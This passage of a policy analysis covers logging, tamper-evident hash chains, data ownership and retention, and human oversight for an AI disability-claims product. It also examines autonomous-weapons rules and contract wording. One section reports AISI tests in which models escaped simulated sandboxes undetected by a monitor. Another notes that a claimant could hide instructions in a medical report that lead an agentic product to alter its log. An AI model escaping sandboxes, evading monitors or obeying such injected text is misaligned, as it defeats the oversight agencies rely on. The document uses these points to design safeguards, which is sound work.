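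Integrators object that they cannot compel developers to reveal more. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement made this argument about the June proposal, pointing out that developers own their models' internal processing logic and do not give it to customers. The objection is convincing for the reasoning text, because even AISI, which has much more bargaining power than an ordinary integrator, has faced restrictions on using it. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

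The objection applies to only a small part of the log entry, though, because most of the entry passes through the integrator's own software. The integrator needs the host's help only for the exact model release, any instructions the host adds, and the host's filters. The Coalition itself accepted that a contractor can document its own prompt configuration, retrieval checks and output samples. The agency can give up any claim to the model's internal reasoning and still require nearly every row of the table.

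### Making tampering visible

The entry helps the worker only if nobody has altered it since 12 March. The integrator has a motive to alter it, because a log that exposes a faulty instruction could cost it the contract. A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. In a chain, the code of each record also depends on the code of the record before it:

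code of record n = H(code of record n − 1, record n)

In a toy version that uses ordinary arithmetic, each record is a number and the starting code is 100. Each new code is the last three digits of the sum of the record and 7 times the previous code.

| Record | Original number | Original code | Number after tampering | Code after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 112 | 412 | 112 |
| 2 | 305 | 089 | 306 | 090 |
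| 3 | 268 | 891 | 268 | 898 |

The agency noted the final code, 891, at the end of the day. Somebody later changed record 2 by a single digit, and the final code became 898. With this toy formula, a forger could get back to 891 by also changing record 3 to 261. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 make such a compensating change practically impossible to find.

A forger with control of the whole log could instead recalculate every code after the altered record. To prevent this, the integrator has to send the latest code each day to a server it cannot alter, such as one run by the agency. Nobody can then rewrite earlier days without causing a mismatch. The chain does not prove that a record was true when the software wrote it, and it cannot reveal a call that the software never recorded. The agency's monthly comparison with its own list of claims would reveal a missing claim, but it might not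 reveal one missing call out of 30.

The product should not write its own log. A separate recorder can sit between the product and the host and copy each request and answer as it passes. The product has no access to the log's storage, and the recorder can add entries but cannot change or delete them. The agency's case management system then adds the caseworker's decision, which never passes through the host.

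If the product kept its own log, a crash that lost a recommendation might also lose the record of it. A programming error that garbled a prompt might garble the logged copy in the same way, so the two would match even though both were wrong. An agentic product can take actions as well as produce text, so if it had access to the log, it might follow an instruction that a claimant had hidden in a medical report and change the entry.

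AISI's December findings suggest that checking a product's actions afterwards is a poor substitute for denying it access. The institute told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a system can reach, while a monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, according to 凤凰网. The share was below 15% for the earlier models.

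AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor also caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. None of this suggests that a claims product would alter its log unprompted, but the agency can rule that out with very little effort by withholding write access.

### Storage, privacy and reading time

Suppliers sometimes say that complete logs would take up too much space. Suppose each of the 30 calls for a claim involves 10,000 tokens, counting both input and output, and each token takes four bytes to store. The log for a month would need

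10,000 claims × 30 calls × 10,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 12,000,000,000 bytes

or 12 gigabytes, which fits easily on a phone. A year of entries would come to 144 gigabytes. At about 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, a typical list price for cloud storage, the agency would pay roughly $3.30 a month to keep them. Scanned documents would take more room. If each file contained 200 scanned pages of 100 kilobytes, the scans would add 200 gigabytes a month. The agency already stores those scans in its case files, so the log can hold a reference and a hash of each page in place of a second copy.

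Privacy is a more serious obstacle. The product may send the same medical passage to the model in many of the 30 calls, and the log then holds a copy from each. Anyone who stole the log would have the medical histories of 10,000 people for every month it covered. The agency can reduce this danger by storing each passage once and encrypting each claim's entries with a separate key. It can then delete a claim by destroying its key. If the hash chain runs over the encrypted text, the codes still match after the deletion, even though nobody can read the record.

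Reading the log takes far more time than most agencies can spare. One claim produces 300,000 tokens, or about 225,000 English words, which would take 15 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A month of entries would occupy about 1,000 full-time readers. Much of the text is repeated because each call includes the same standing instructions.

Under the sample contract term, the agency checks 50 records a month for completeness. Reading every word would take 750 hours, but software can do most of this check by looking for empty fields and gaps in the sequence numbers. An analyst would then read only the final call, the caseworker's reason and any call in which a filter removed text or a search failed. At 20 minutes each, the 50 records would take about two working days.

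## Who owns, keeps and reads the logs

An appeal officer can use the log entry for the warehouse worker's claim only if somebody still has it and will hand it over. The entry could be in the agency's storage, on the integrator's servers, or with the company that runs the model.

### Three places to keep a log

| | Agency keeps it | Integrator keeps it | Host or developer keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
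| Who can read it | Staff and auditors the agency chooses | The integrator's staff, and the agency as far as the contract allows | The company's staff, under its own rules |
| Who can withhold it | The agency, from claimants and the public | The integrator, from the agency | The company, from everyone else in the chain |
| Who can alter or delete it | The agency's administrators | The integrator's administrators | The company, often on a fixed schedule |
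| Main weakness | It holds only what the integrator sends | The integrator may have caused the error | It covers calls to the model and nothing the caseworker did |

A developer that runs its own model can keep a log of each call, but when the model runs on Amazon's Bedrock service, the developer has no such log because it never receives the prompts. A hash chain can reveal that someone altered a log entry, but it does not make a company hand the entry over.

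The agency is usually the best party to keep the logs, partly because claimants have legal rights against it. Under the US Privacy Act, citizens and permanent residents can generally ask an agency for records about themselves that it retrieves by name or identifying number. A log that staff search by claim number should normally be covered. Claimants have no similar federal right against the integrator or the host.

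An agency can also have a motive to withhold a log, because the entry that shows the integrator's faulty instruction also shows that a caseworker signed the refusal after four minutes. The agency should therefore send the entry to the appeal officer and the claimant in every appeal, without waiting for a request.

### What happened when Fujitsu held the records

The Horizon case in Britain shows the harm that can follow when a supplier holds records that the people accused cannot see. Horizon was accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied and ran it for the Post Office, a state-owned company that began installing it in branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

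Fujitsu kept an audit store of the transactions that each branch's terminals recorded. Subpostmasters could look up their branch's transactions on site for about 42 days, later 60, but lost this access if the Post Office suspended them. They could not search the audit store, and the Post Office had to ask Fujitsu to extract data from it. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu included a yearly allowance of requests, 720 in later years, and Fujitsu charged for any more. In many prosecutions the Post Office never obtained the audit data.

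English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Fujitsu held much of that evidence and also kept a log of known errors. The Post Office resisted disclosing that log when 555 claimants sued it.

In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that the first version of Horizon was not "remotely robust" and that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that some of the transactions they inserted could look like the subpostmaster's own. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and condemned the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew.

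A public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams found that employees of Fujitsu and the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the early system could produce errors. The Post Office still maintained that its data was always accurate.

Better access to the audit store would not have prevented all of this, because the Post Office chose not to use its allowance more often. But limiting requests and charging for them gives officials a reason not to check the records. The claims product recommends refusing about 3,400 people a month. If 340 of them appealed each month, and each appeal needed one request, an allowance of 720 requests a year would run out in just over two months. The benefits agency avoids this problem if the integrator delivers every entry automatically, as the sample contract term requires.

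### Whether logs are Government Data

An agency that leaves its logs with the integrator needs to know who owns them. Under the GSA clause, ownership depends on the definition of "Data Outputs". Data Outputs and "Data Inputs" together make up Government Data.

GSA's March draft listed metadata and logs among the Data Outputs. The government would have owned them, and suppliers could have used them only to perform or support the contract, unless the contracting officer authorised other uses. The draft exempted technical data, such as token counts and processing times, if it contained no government data or "government usage context", a term GSA did not define.

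The June proposal did not define it either. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, Tillipman (2026) argued that the gap mattered because operational records can reveal an agency's priorities and weaknesses even if they contain no prompts. For example, a surge in use at one office might reveal a backlog. She accepted that suppliers need some technical data to run their services, but objected that the supplier would decide which records were exempt, inside its own systems, without having to record how it decided. By the time an official asked about a record, the supplier might have reused or deleted it.

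Tillipman proposed a test with three questions:

- Does the information exist in this form because the government used the system under the contract?
- Does it reveal how the government works, and not only how the system performed?
- If no single record reveals this, do the records together support a material inference about the government's nonpublic activities?

Some other commenters asked GSA for a simpler rule that would exclude metadata and logs from Data Outputs altogether, according to Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm that summarised GSA's listening session in July.

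The September text contains something from each proposal. Mondaq reports that the text excludes metadata and logs from Data Outputs and lists "service-generated data" and analytics among the materials that remain the contractor's. But FedScoop reports that it now defines government usage context in terms that resemble Tillipman's test.

In the drafts, usage context limited the exception for technical data. The better reading is probably that this limit still applies, so a log that reveals how an agency works would remain Government Data. If every log fell outside Government Data, the new definition would have little purpose. But Mondaq describes the exception without any such limit, and a supplier could rely on that simpler reading.

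Both readings lead to the same result for most of the text in the worker's entry. His medical file is a Data Input and the recommendation is a Data Output, and copying them into a log should not change who owns them. The integrator may claim its standing instructions as its own configuration, but the agency would still have good reason to demand a copy.

The readings of the exclusion differ on the rest of the entry. The rate at which each office overrules the product shows how the agency works, so it would probably remain Government Data on the narrower reading. A line showing that the host's filter ran at 10:42 mainly concerns the system's performance, so the supplier could probably keep it on either reading. But the appeal officer needs that line to learn that a filter, not the model, removed a sentence from the output.

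If the agency lost ownership of a log, it would also lose the protection of the clause's reuse limits, export duty and deletion duty, which all apply to Government Data. An integrator could keep a log excluded from Government Data for years and use it to improve its product, and the agency would have no right under those terms to a copy.

The step summaries and administrative audit trail that MeriTalk describes would give the agency some access to the log, whoever owns it. But the duty to provide them applies to a working product, so access may end when the service does. The agency should download the audit trail every day.

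The audit trail contains summaries rather than full reasoning traces. GSA kept this approach even though, according to Alston & Bird, commenters at the listening session preferred access to the full traces and warned that summaries could give a false sense of security.

The benefits agency can avoid most of these arguments by putting this sentence in its order: "Every record of the processing of an Agency claim, including metadata, is Government Data, and the Contractor shall deliver a copy to the Agency." Suppliers may ask for an exception for data they need to bill customers and keep servers running. The agency can let them keep a copy for those purposes.

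### Privacy rules that can remove evidence

A log of disability claims is sensitive, and the rules that protect it can also make errors harder to investigate. GSA's March draft required "eyes off" handling, under which suppliers' staff could read Government Data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The supplier had to log and justify each instance of human access and let the government see that record.

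This protects the worker from a curious engineer, but it could also obstruct an audit. If the agency sends an outside expert to the integrator's office to read 50 entries, the integrator might object that an audit is neither part of providing the system nor a response to an incident. The agency should state in the order that auditors may read the log.

Strict limits on access can also prevent repairs. An engineer who isn't allowed to open the worker's entry would struggle to find out that the search software skipped page 2 of the surgeon's letter. Commenters at the listening session asked for defined exceptions to let people see encrypted data for troubleshooting. In the final text, companies that provide hosting, support, security or maintenance may access Government Data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, according to FedScoop. That wording would probably allow the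 repair, but the parties could disagree about how many files the engineer needs to open.

Detecting misuse is a separate reason for suppliers to want access. Someone who stole a caseworker's password could use the product to extract thousands of medical histories, and the host might notice the unusual pattern before the agency did. Some hosts therefore insist on keeping prompts and answers for a time, as Amazon does for up to 30 days with certain Claude models. A reasonable compromise is to let software scan all traffic and let staff read only the calls it flags. The March draft's rule on visible access would then let the agency check how often staff read them.

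A host that stores no prompts or answers, an arrangement known as zero retention, has nothing to preserve when a court orders it to keep evidence. In May 2025 a US judge hearing copyright claims by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers who used its zero-retention service.

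Zero retention at the host is compatible with oversight if the recorder between the product and the host has already sent the agency a copy of each call. The agency should test that the recorder does this before turning off storage at the host. If the recorder then fails for a day, the text of the calls for about 500 claims could be permanently lost.

Evidence can also be lost when the contract ends. According to Legal 500, contractors must then permanently delete Government Data, including caches, backups and derivatives, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Suppose the integrator holds the only log and its contract ends on 30 September, while the worker's appeal is still pending. If the integrator deletes the log on time, it complies with the clause but destroys the worker's evidence.

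The clause also requires contractors to support the export of Government Data in open or standard formats. The agency should state explicitly that the integrator exports the log first, the agency then opens a sample and compares the number of entries with its own list of claims, and the contracting officer allows deletion only after that check. Federal agencies also may destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, and a supplier's deletion date does not change that schedule.

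### Retention periods and the length of an appeal

Minimum retention periods mean little without knowing what starts the clock and which kind of log they cover.

| Rule | Minimum period | What starts the clock | Effect on the worker's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Six months | Unstated; presumably the creation of each log | Deletion possible from 12 September |
| OMB memorandum M-21-31 (2021), most security logs | 12 months in active storage, then 18 in cold storage | The creation of the log | None, unless the security log contains the decision record |
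| GSA's March draft | 90 days | A security incident involving Government Data | None, because a wrong refusal is not a security incident |
| GSA clause, final text | 90 days | An incident affecting Government Data in an LLM | None, for the same reason |

The AI Act treats systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. It requires both the provider and the public body that uses the system to keep automatically generated logs, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the integrator holds all the logs, the agency may have none to keep. A log held only by the model's host may fall outside both duties, because the host may be neither the provider nor the user of the claims product.

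These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions. Six months is only the minimum retention period. The Act requires a period that suits the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can set different limits. A European agency could therefore justify keeping logs for as long as claimants can appeal.

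In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-21-31 required federal agencies to keep most categories of security log for 30 months. The requirement was meant to help investigators trace intrusions that had gone unnoticed for a long time, and even a complete security log may show only who signed in and when. The budget office has replaced or withdrawn several technology memoranda since 2025, so an agency should confirm that the 30-month period still applies before copying it into a contract.

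GSA's 90-day rule is narrower still, because it is meant for investigating security breaches, not for keeping evidence of ordinary decisions. The March draft counted the days from the incident itself, so if an intruder copied files on 12 March and the supplier noticed in July, the minimum period would already have ended. According to Legal 500, the final clause also requires 90 days of preservation, along with a report of any incident within 72 hours of its discovery. Ninety days may be enough for investigators if they find the breach quickly.

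Appeals take much longer. Social Security's disability programme gives claimants 60 days to request each of four kinds of review: a reconsideration, a hearing, a review by the Appeals Council and a case in federal court. If the worker had the same deadlines and used nearly all of each one, a seven-month reconsideration would end in mid-December, three months after a log kept for six months could have been deleted. If the hearing then took ten months and the Appeals Council a year, he could still file a court case 37 months after the refusal.

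Veterans generally have a year to seek review of a VA benefits decision. Under a six-month retention rule, the log could be deleted while a veteran still had about six months to seek review.

Longer retention costs little. At the earlier estimate of 12 gigabytes a month, 37 months of entries would take up 444 gigabytes, which would cost about $10 a month to store at 2.3 cents a gigabyte. Privacy is a stronger objection than cost, because anyone who stole a longer log would get more data.

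The agency can limit this risk by tying deletion to the claim instead of a calendar date. It keeps the complete entry until the last deadline for an appeal has passed or, if the person appeals, until the final decision. It then destroys that claim's encryption key, if its records schedule allows. The agency may be able to do this much sooner for someone who was granted benefits in full and has no reason to appeal. It could also remove names and other identifying details from a small random sample and keep that sample longer to test future products.

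## What rules and contracts say about human decisions

The log entry for the warehouse worker's claim shows that a caseworker accepted the recommended refusal after four minutes. She formally decided the claim, but whether she could have decided it differently in practice depends on the time, evidence and authority the agency gave her. Laws and contracts differ widely in how much of each they require agencies to provide.

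### Four ways to involve a person

A rule that calls for "human oversight" could mean any of four arrangements:

- Advice: the caseworker reads the medical file and decides the claim herself, with the product's recommendation as a second opinion.
- Approval: the product drafts the decision, but no letter goes out until the caseworker approves it.
- Interruption: the product decides claims and sends letters by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it.
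- Later review: an official examines a decision after it has taken effect, because the claimant appealed or because the agency checks a sample.

Each arrangement works only if the person has certain things.

| The person needs | Advice | Approval | Interruption | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The whole medical file and the recommendation | The draft letter and the evidence for and against it | Live counts of refusals, and an alarm when they jump | The log entry, the file and any new evidence |
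| Time | About half an hour per claim | Enough to check the evidence before the letter goes | A delay between each decision and its effect | A hearing date before the claimant runs out of money |
| Competence | Knowledge of the eligibility rules and medical evidence | The same, plus the product's usual mistakes | The ability to tell a fault from a normal change in caseload | The ability to reconstruct a decision that someone else made |
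| Legal power | To grant or refuse | To withhold approval, with no automatic approval if she does nothing | To stop the product without asking anyone | To reverse the refusal and order back payments |
| Workable alternative | A way to decide without the product | A queue for claims whose drafts she rejects | Staff who can take over the claims | A fresh decision by hand |

Staffing largely determines whether caseworkers treat an AI system's output as advice or simply approve it. Reviewing 10,000 claims a month at half an hour each takes 5,000 hours, or about 33 full-time caseworkers. At four minutes each, it takes about 670 hours, or fewer than five caseworkers. If an agency employs five people for this work, they are approving the system's output, even if agency policy calls the product advisory.

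For a supervisor to interrupt the product before faulty letters go out, the agency needs to delay sending them. At 500 claims a day, the product would send about one letter a minute. If the supervisor noticed a fault after three hours, nearly 190 letters would have gone out. If the agency held every letter for two working days, it could still correct the latest 1,000 decisions before anyone received them.

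Later review helps only people who appeal or whose cases the agency samples. If one in ten of the 3,400 people refused each month appeals and the agency samples none of the rest, nobody reviews the other 3,060 refusals.

An agency can combine these arrangements. It could let the product grant clear claims at once, check a sample of those grants later, and leave every refusal to a caseworker who has half an hour to spend on it. Refusals need the closer review because a wrong one may make someone lose their home, while a wrong grant costs the agency money. Requiring a full human decision on every claim would make people with clear claims wait longer.

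### The White House rules on high-impact AI

Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets the main rules for US agencies outside national security. Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, where the output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision.

Vought presumes that AI used to decide benefit claims is high-impact, and human oversight alone does not take a system out of that category. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing that the output is not a principal basis for the decision. The benefits agency might argue that its product is only advisory. That argument would be reasonable if reviewers had half an hour for each claim, but weak if they had four minutes.

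For high-impact uses, agencies must train the people who operate the system and ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". They must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Vought allows them to use an existing appeals process for the review, but does not specify what oversight is suitable. Some flexibility makes sense because, as he points out, an automatic safety mechanism may have to act before anyone could approve the action. But a benefits agency could read "suitable" as permission to let the product refuse claims and involve people only on appeal.

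Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in or out of a pilot when possible.

The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that meeting it would, on balance, increase the risk to people's safety or rights, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary with the reasons, as far as law and policy allow.

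The second ground for a waiver could cover many situations. If the benefits agency had cut half its caseworkers, it could argue that a proper human review of each refusal would impede critical operations, even though its own cuts had caused the problem. Publication at least lets outsiders challenge such reasoning. The warehouse worker could not enforce M-25-21 in court, because it governs agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public.

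The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also forbids officials to rely solely on AI outputs when they deny government benefits. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a 2026 revision of the department's AI policy keeps this ban but lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the department can waive its own rules without independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date.

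DHS waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the conditions in M-25-21 should still apply when the officer waives one of that memorandum's requirements. But the ban on relying solely on AI is DHS's own rule, and Bowman's criticism seems right for that rule. The word "solely" also weakens the ban, which, read literally, would permit a refusal that a caseworker approved after four minutes.

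### When European law treats a decision as automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also uses the word "solely", and the EU's highest court has read it less literally. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents, or a national or EU law that contains safeguards allows it. German social law, for example, lets authorities issue fully automated decisions when nothing about the case calls for an official. The exceptions are narrower for health data, which nearly every disability claim contains.

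In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise people would have been left without protection, because SCHUFA understood the score but would not have counted as making a decision, and the bank could not have explained the score.

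The ruling could apply to the claims product. Before the March sentence, caseworkers accepted 95% of the recommended refusals. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. But the Court of Justice set no percentage, and a high acceptance rate may simply mean that the product is usually right. A caseworker with the medical file can also check a recommendation in a way that a bank could not check a SCHUFA score.

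Guidelines from European data protection authorities offer a more useful test, which is whether the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A caseworker who spends half an hour on the full file would probably pass, but one who approves a refusal after four minutes might not. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so a European agency should check the text in force before relying on these details.

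Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with the design of a system rather than with individual decisions. Providers of high-risk systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
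- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the body that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover most of what the caseworker needs, although neither mentions time. Neither article requires her to approve each refusal. Article 14 requires human confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For those systems, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

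The postponement to 2 December 2027 covers both articles for benefit systems. The Act as first adopted gave some systems already in use by public authorities until August 2030. An agency that buys a system now can make the same duties apply sooner by writing them into its contract.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is even more flexible. According to the Pentagon's 2023 summary, these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

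This requirement concerns design, and the word "appropriate" lets the department decide how much judgment is needed. The 2023 directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets by itself. A commander might exercise the required judgment by switching on a ship's missile defences hours before they fire. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

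The wording is defensible. Nobody has time to approve each shot at a missile that will arrive in seconds, and a single strict rule for every weapon would forbid systems that protect a crew. America's allies use similar terms. The Cove, an Australian Army forum, cites Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine that moves toward less human involvement. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the doctrine describes humans as currently initiating actions but envisages systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans would then interrupt actions rather than approve them beforehand. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions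 and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

On 5 June President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The 90 days ended on 3 September, so a contract that cites the directive should give the date of the version used.

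Congress could set a firmer rule than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite alone. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June to keep humans in charge of lethal force. The provision would bind the Pentagon only if Congress enacted it.

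### A tool that nobody has to use

The GSA clause also covers human oversight, and requires the supplier to give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", as quoted by MeriTalk. "Commercially reasonable" lets the supplier consider cost, but the rest of the sentence leaves larger gaps.

"Means" are tools, such as a review screen or an override button. The words "to implement" leave the oversight itself to the government. The clause binds the contractor, so it does not oblige any official to use those tools. The product could refuse 3,400 people a month without anyone reviewing the refusals, and the integrator would still have complied with this sentence.

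The tools go to "the Government", not necessarily to the person who makes the decision. The integrator could give the override function only to two administrators, and the caseworker would have to send them a request each time she disagreed with the product.

The sentence does not specify what kind of "human oversight" the tools must support, so any of the four arrangements might satisfy it. It also leaves unclear whether "intervention" means reversing one recommendation or shutting down the whole product. If shutdown were the only option, a caseworker who doubted that the warehouse worker's claim should be refused would have to hold up 500 claims a day to prevent the refusal.

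Finally, the duty applies "for the contracted use case". If the agency bought the product for new claims and later used it to choose existing claimants for reassessment, the integrator could argue that it owes no oversight tools for the second use.

GSA reasonably asked suppliers only for tools, because a software company cannot order federal officials to read files. The clause also requires contractors to provide guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance depends on how the agency sets up the LLM, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That could help an agency that doesn't know how to configure the review screen it wants to use.

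In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), the alliance and other civil rights groups had asked GSA to go further, with oversight that officials could exercise in practice and an explicit ban on automated benefit denials without human review. GSA could have included such a ban as a limit on what the product may do, without giving the supplier authority over officials.

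### Human control only where a rule already requires it

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026) reproduces part of the company's agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks and sets out three "red lines". Two of them concern human control and bar OpenAI's technology from directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, but the contract wording in the post is narrower.

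The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes". The system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but this limit applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The system also may not make other high-stakes decisions that law, regulation, or Department policy already requires a human to approve.

The limit therefore depends entirely on other rules. Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any particular weapon, so it is hard to name a use of autonomous weapons that the directive allows and this wording forbids. The word "independently" narrows the limit further. Even if an officer has only a few seconds to approve each target the system proposes, the Pentagon could argue that the system is not directing the weapon independently.

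A similar term in the benefits agency's contract would let the product decide any claim unless law or agency policy required a caseworker. The agency could remove the limit by changing its policy, without asking the integrator. The wording still has some value to a supplier, because if the Pentagon broke its own policy on human control, it would also break the contract. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement over a violation.

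OpenAI argues that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to those standards even if the government later relaxes them. The best support for this reading is that the contract cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

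Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, reject this reading. They argue that the sentence citing the directive only describes what the directive requires and does not make it part of the contract. They also point out that lawyers who want to fix the law at the date of signing use a freezing clause, which is found mainly in international investment agreements. Nobody would need such a clause if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing, and the published wording doesn't contain one.

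They support this with more than a century of Supreme Court decisions. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railway had given free lifetime passes to a couple to settle their injury claim. Congress later banned free passes, and the Court refused to enforce the agreement. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes", which Howard and Versweyveld take to include statutes Congress passed later. They add that the government cannot contract away its power to legislate, so even a clause that explicitly froze the applicable law might fail.

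Their argument from the text is convincing, because the sentence with the date concerns verification, validation and testing. Even if it did freeze the 2023 directive, it would preserve a duty to test weapons but wouldn't protect a person's power to decide.

The court cases show only that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law. The Pentagon could still promise not to use a product in a certain way, which would leave Congress free to legislate. In *Winstar*, the Court held the government liable to savings banks for breaking a separate promise about how they could keep their accounts. A plain promise that OpenAI's system will never direct a weapon without a person's approval might therefore support at least a claim for damages, but the published wording does not include such a promise.

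Howard and Versweyveld also quote Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who points out that the Pentagon can change its own policies "whenever it wants". Three months later, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. A looser directive would, on their reading, also loosen the limit in OpenAI's contract.

Unpublished parts of the agreement may contain a firmer promise, although Howard and Versweyveld would be surprised if OpenAI had kept its best language private. OpenAI also relies on protections other than this wording, including its control of the safety stack and its refusal to install models on devices outside the cloud.

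### What a stronger clause would name

The benefits agency can avoid the gaps in both texts by naming the decision, the role of the person who makes it, the evidence she sees, her power to refuse the recommendation and her protection when she does. The integrator can promise only what its product will do, so the agency needs a contract term and a rule for its own managers. The contract term could read:

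> The product shall not refuse, reduce or end a disability benefit, even if a law or Agency policy would permit it. Only a Claims Officer employed by the Agency may make that decision. Before the officer decides, the product shall display the complete medical file, the passages the model received, and the recommendation with its reasons. The officer shall be able to reject the recommendation, request more evidence or decide without the product, in no more steps than it takes to accept the recommendation. The product shall send nothing if the officer takes no action. These terms apply to all of the Agency's uses of the product.

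Under the first sentence, the limit would stay in place even if the agency changed its policy, which removes the weakness in OpenAI's wording. The agency could still seek an amendment, but both parties generally have to agree in writing to change the terms of a federal contract for commercial products. The last sentence covers uses that the agency adds later.

The agency's own rule could read:

> Managers shall allow a Claims Officer an average of at least 30 minutes for each recommended refusal. No manager may set a target for agreement with the product or lower an officer's rating for disagreeing with it. An officer who finds the same fault in several recommendations may suspend similar ones for one working day without permission.

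At 3,400 recommended refusals a month, the time allowance would take 1,700 hours, or about 11 full-time caseworkers. Giving every claim the same attention would take three times as many. The protection covers only disagreement with the product, so a manager could still correct an officer who misapplied the eligibility rules.

The integrator has no reason to enforce this second text, and claimants usually cannot enforce an internal memo. But American courts can generally hold an agency to its own binding regulations. If the agency issued the rule as a binding regulation, the warehouse worker could argue on appeal that the agency's managers had not given the caseworker the time the rule required.

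## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

With half an hour and the full medical file, the caseworker might have found page 2 of the surgeon's letter and granted the warehouse worker's claim. She might also have read every page and still agreed with the product, or overruled a correct recommendation in the next file. The value of review depends on how often each happens.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

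Suppose the product gives the wrong result for a share e of claims. Reviewers catch and correct a share c of those errors, and they wrongly overturn a share f of the correct results. After review, the share of claims with a wrong result is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without review it is simply e. Review therefore lowers total error only when

e × c > (1 − e) × f

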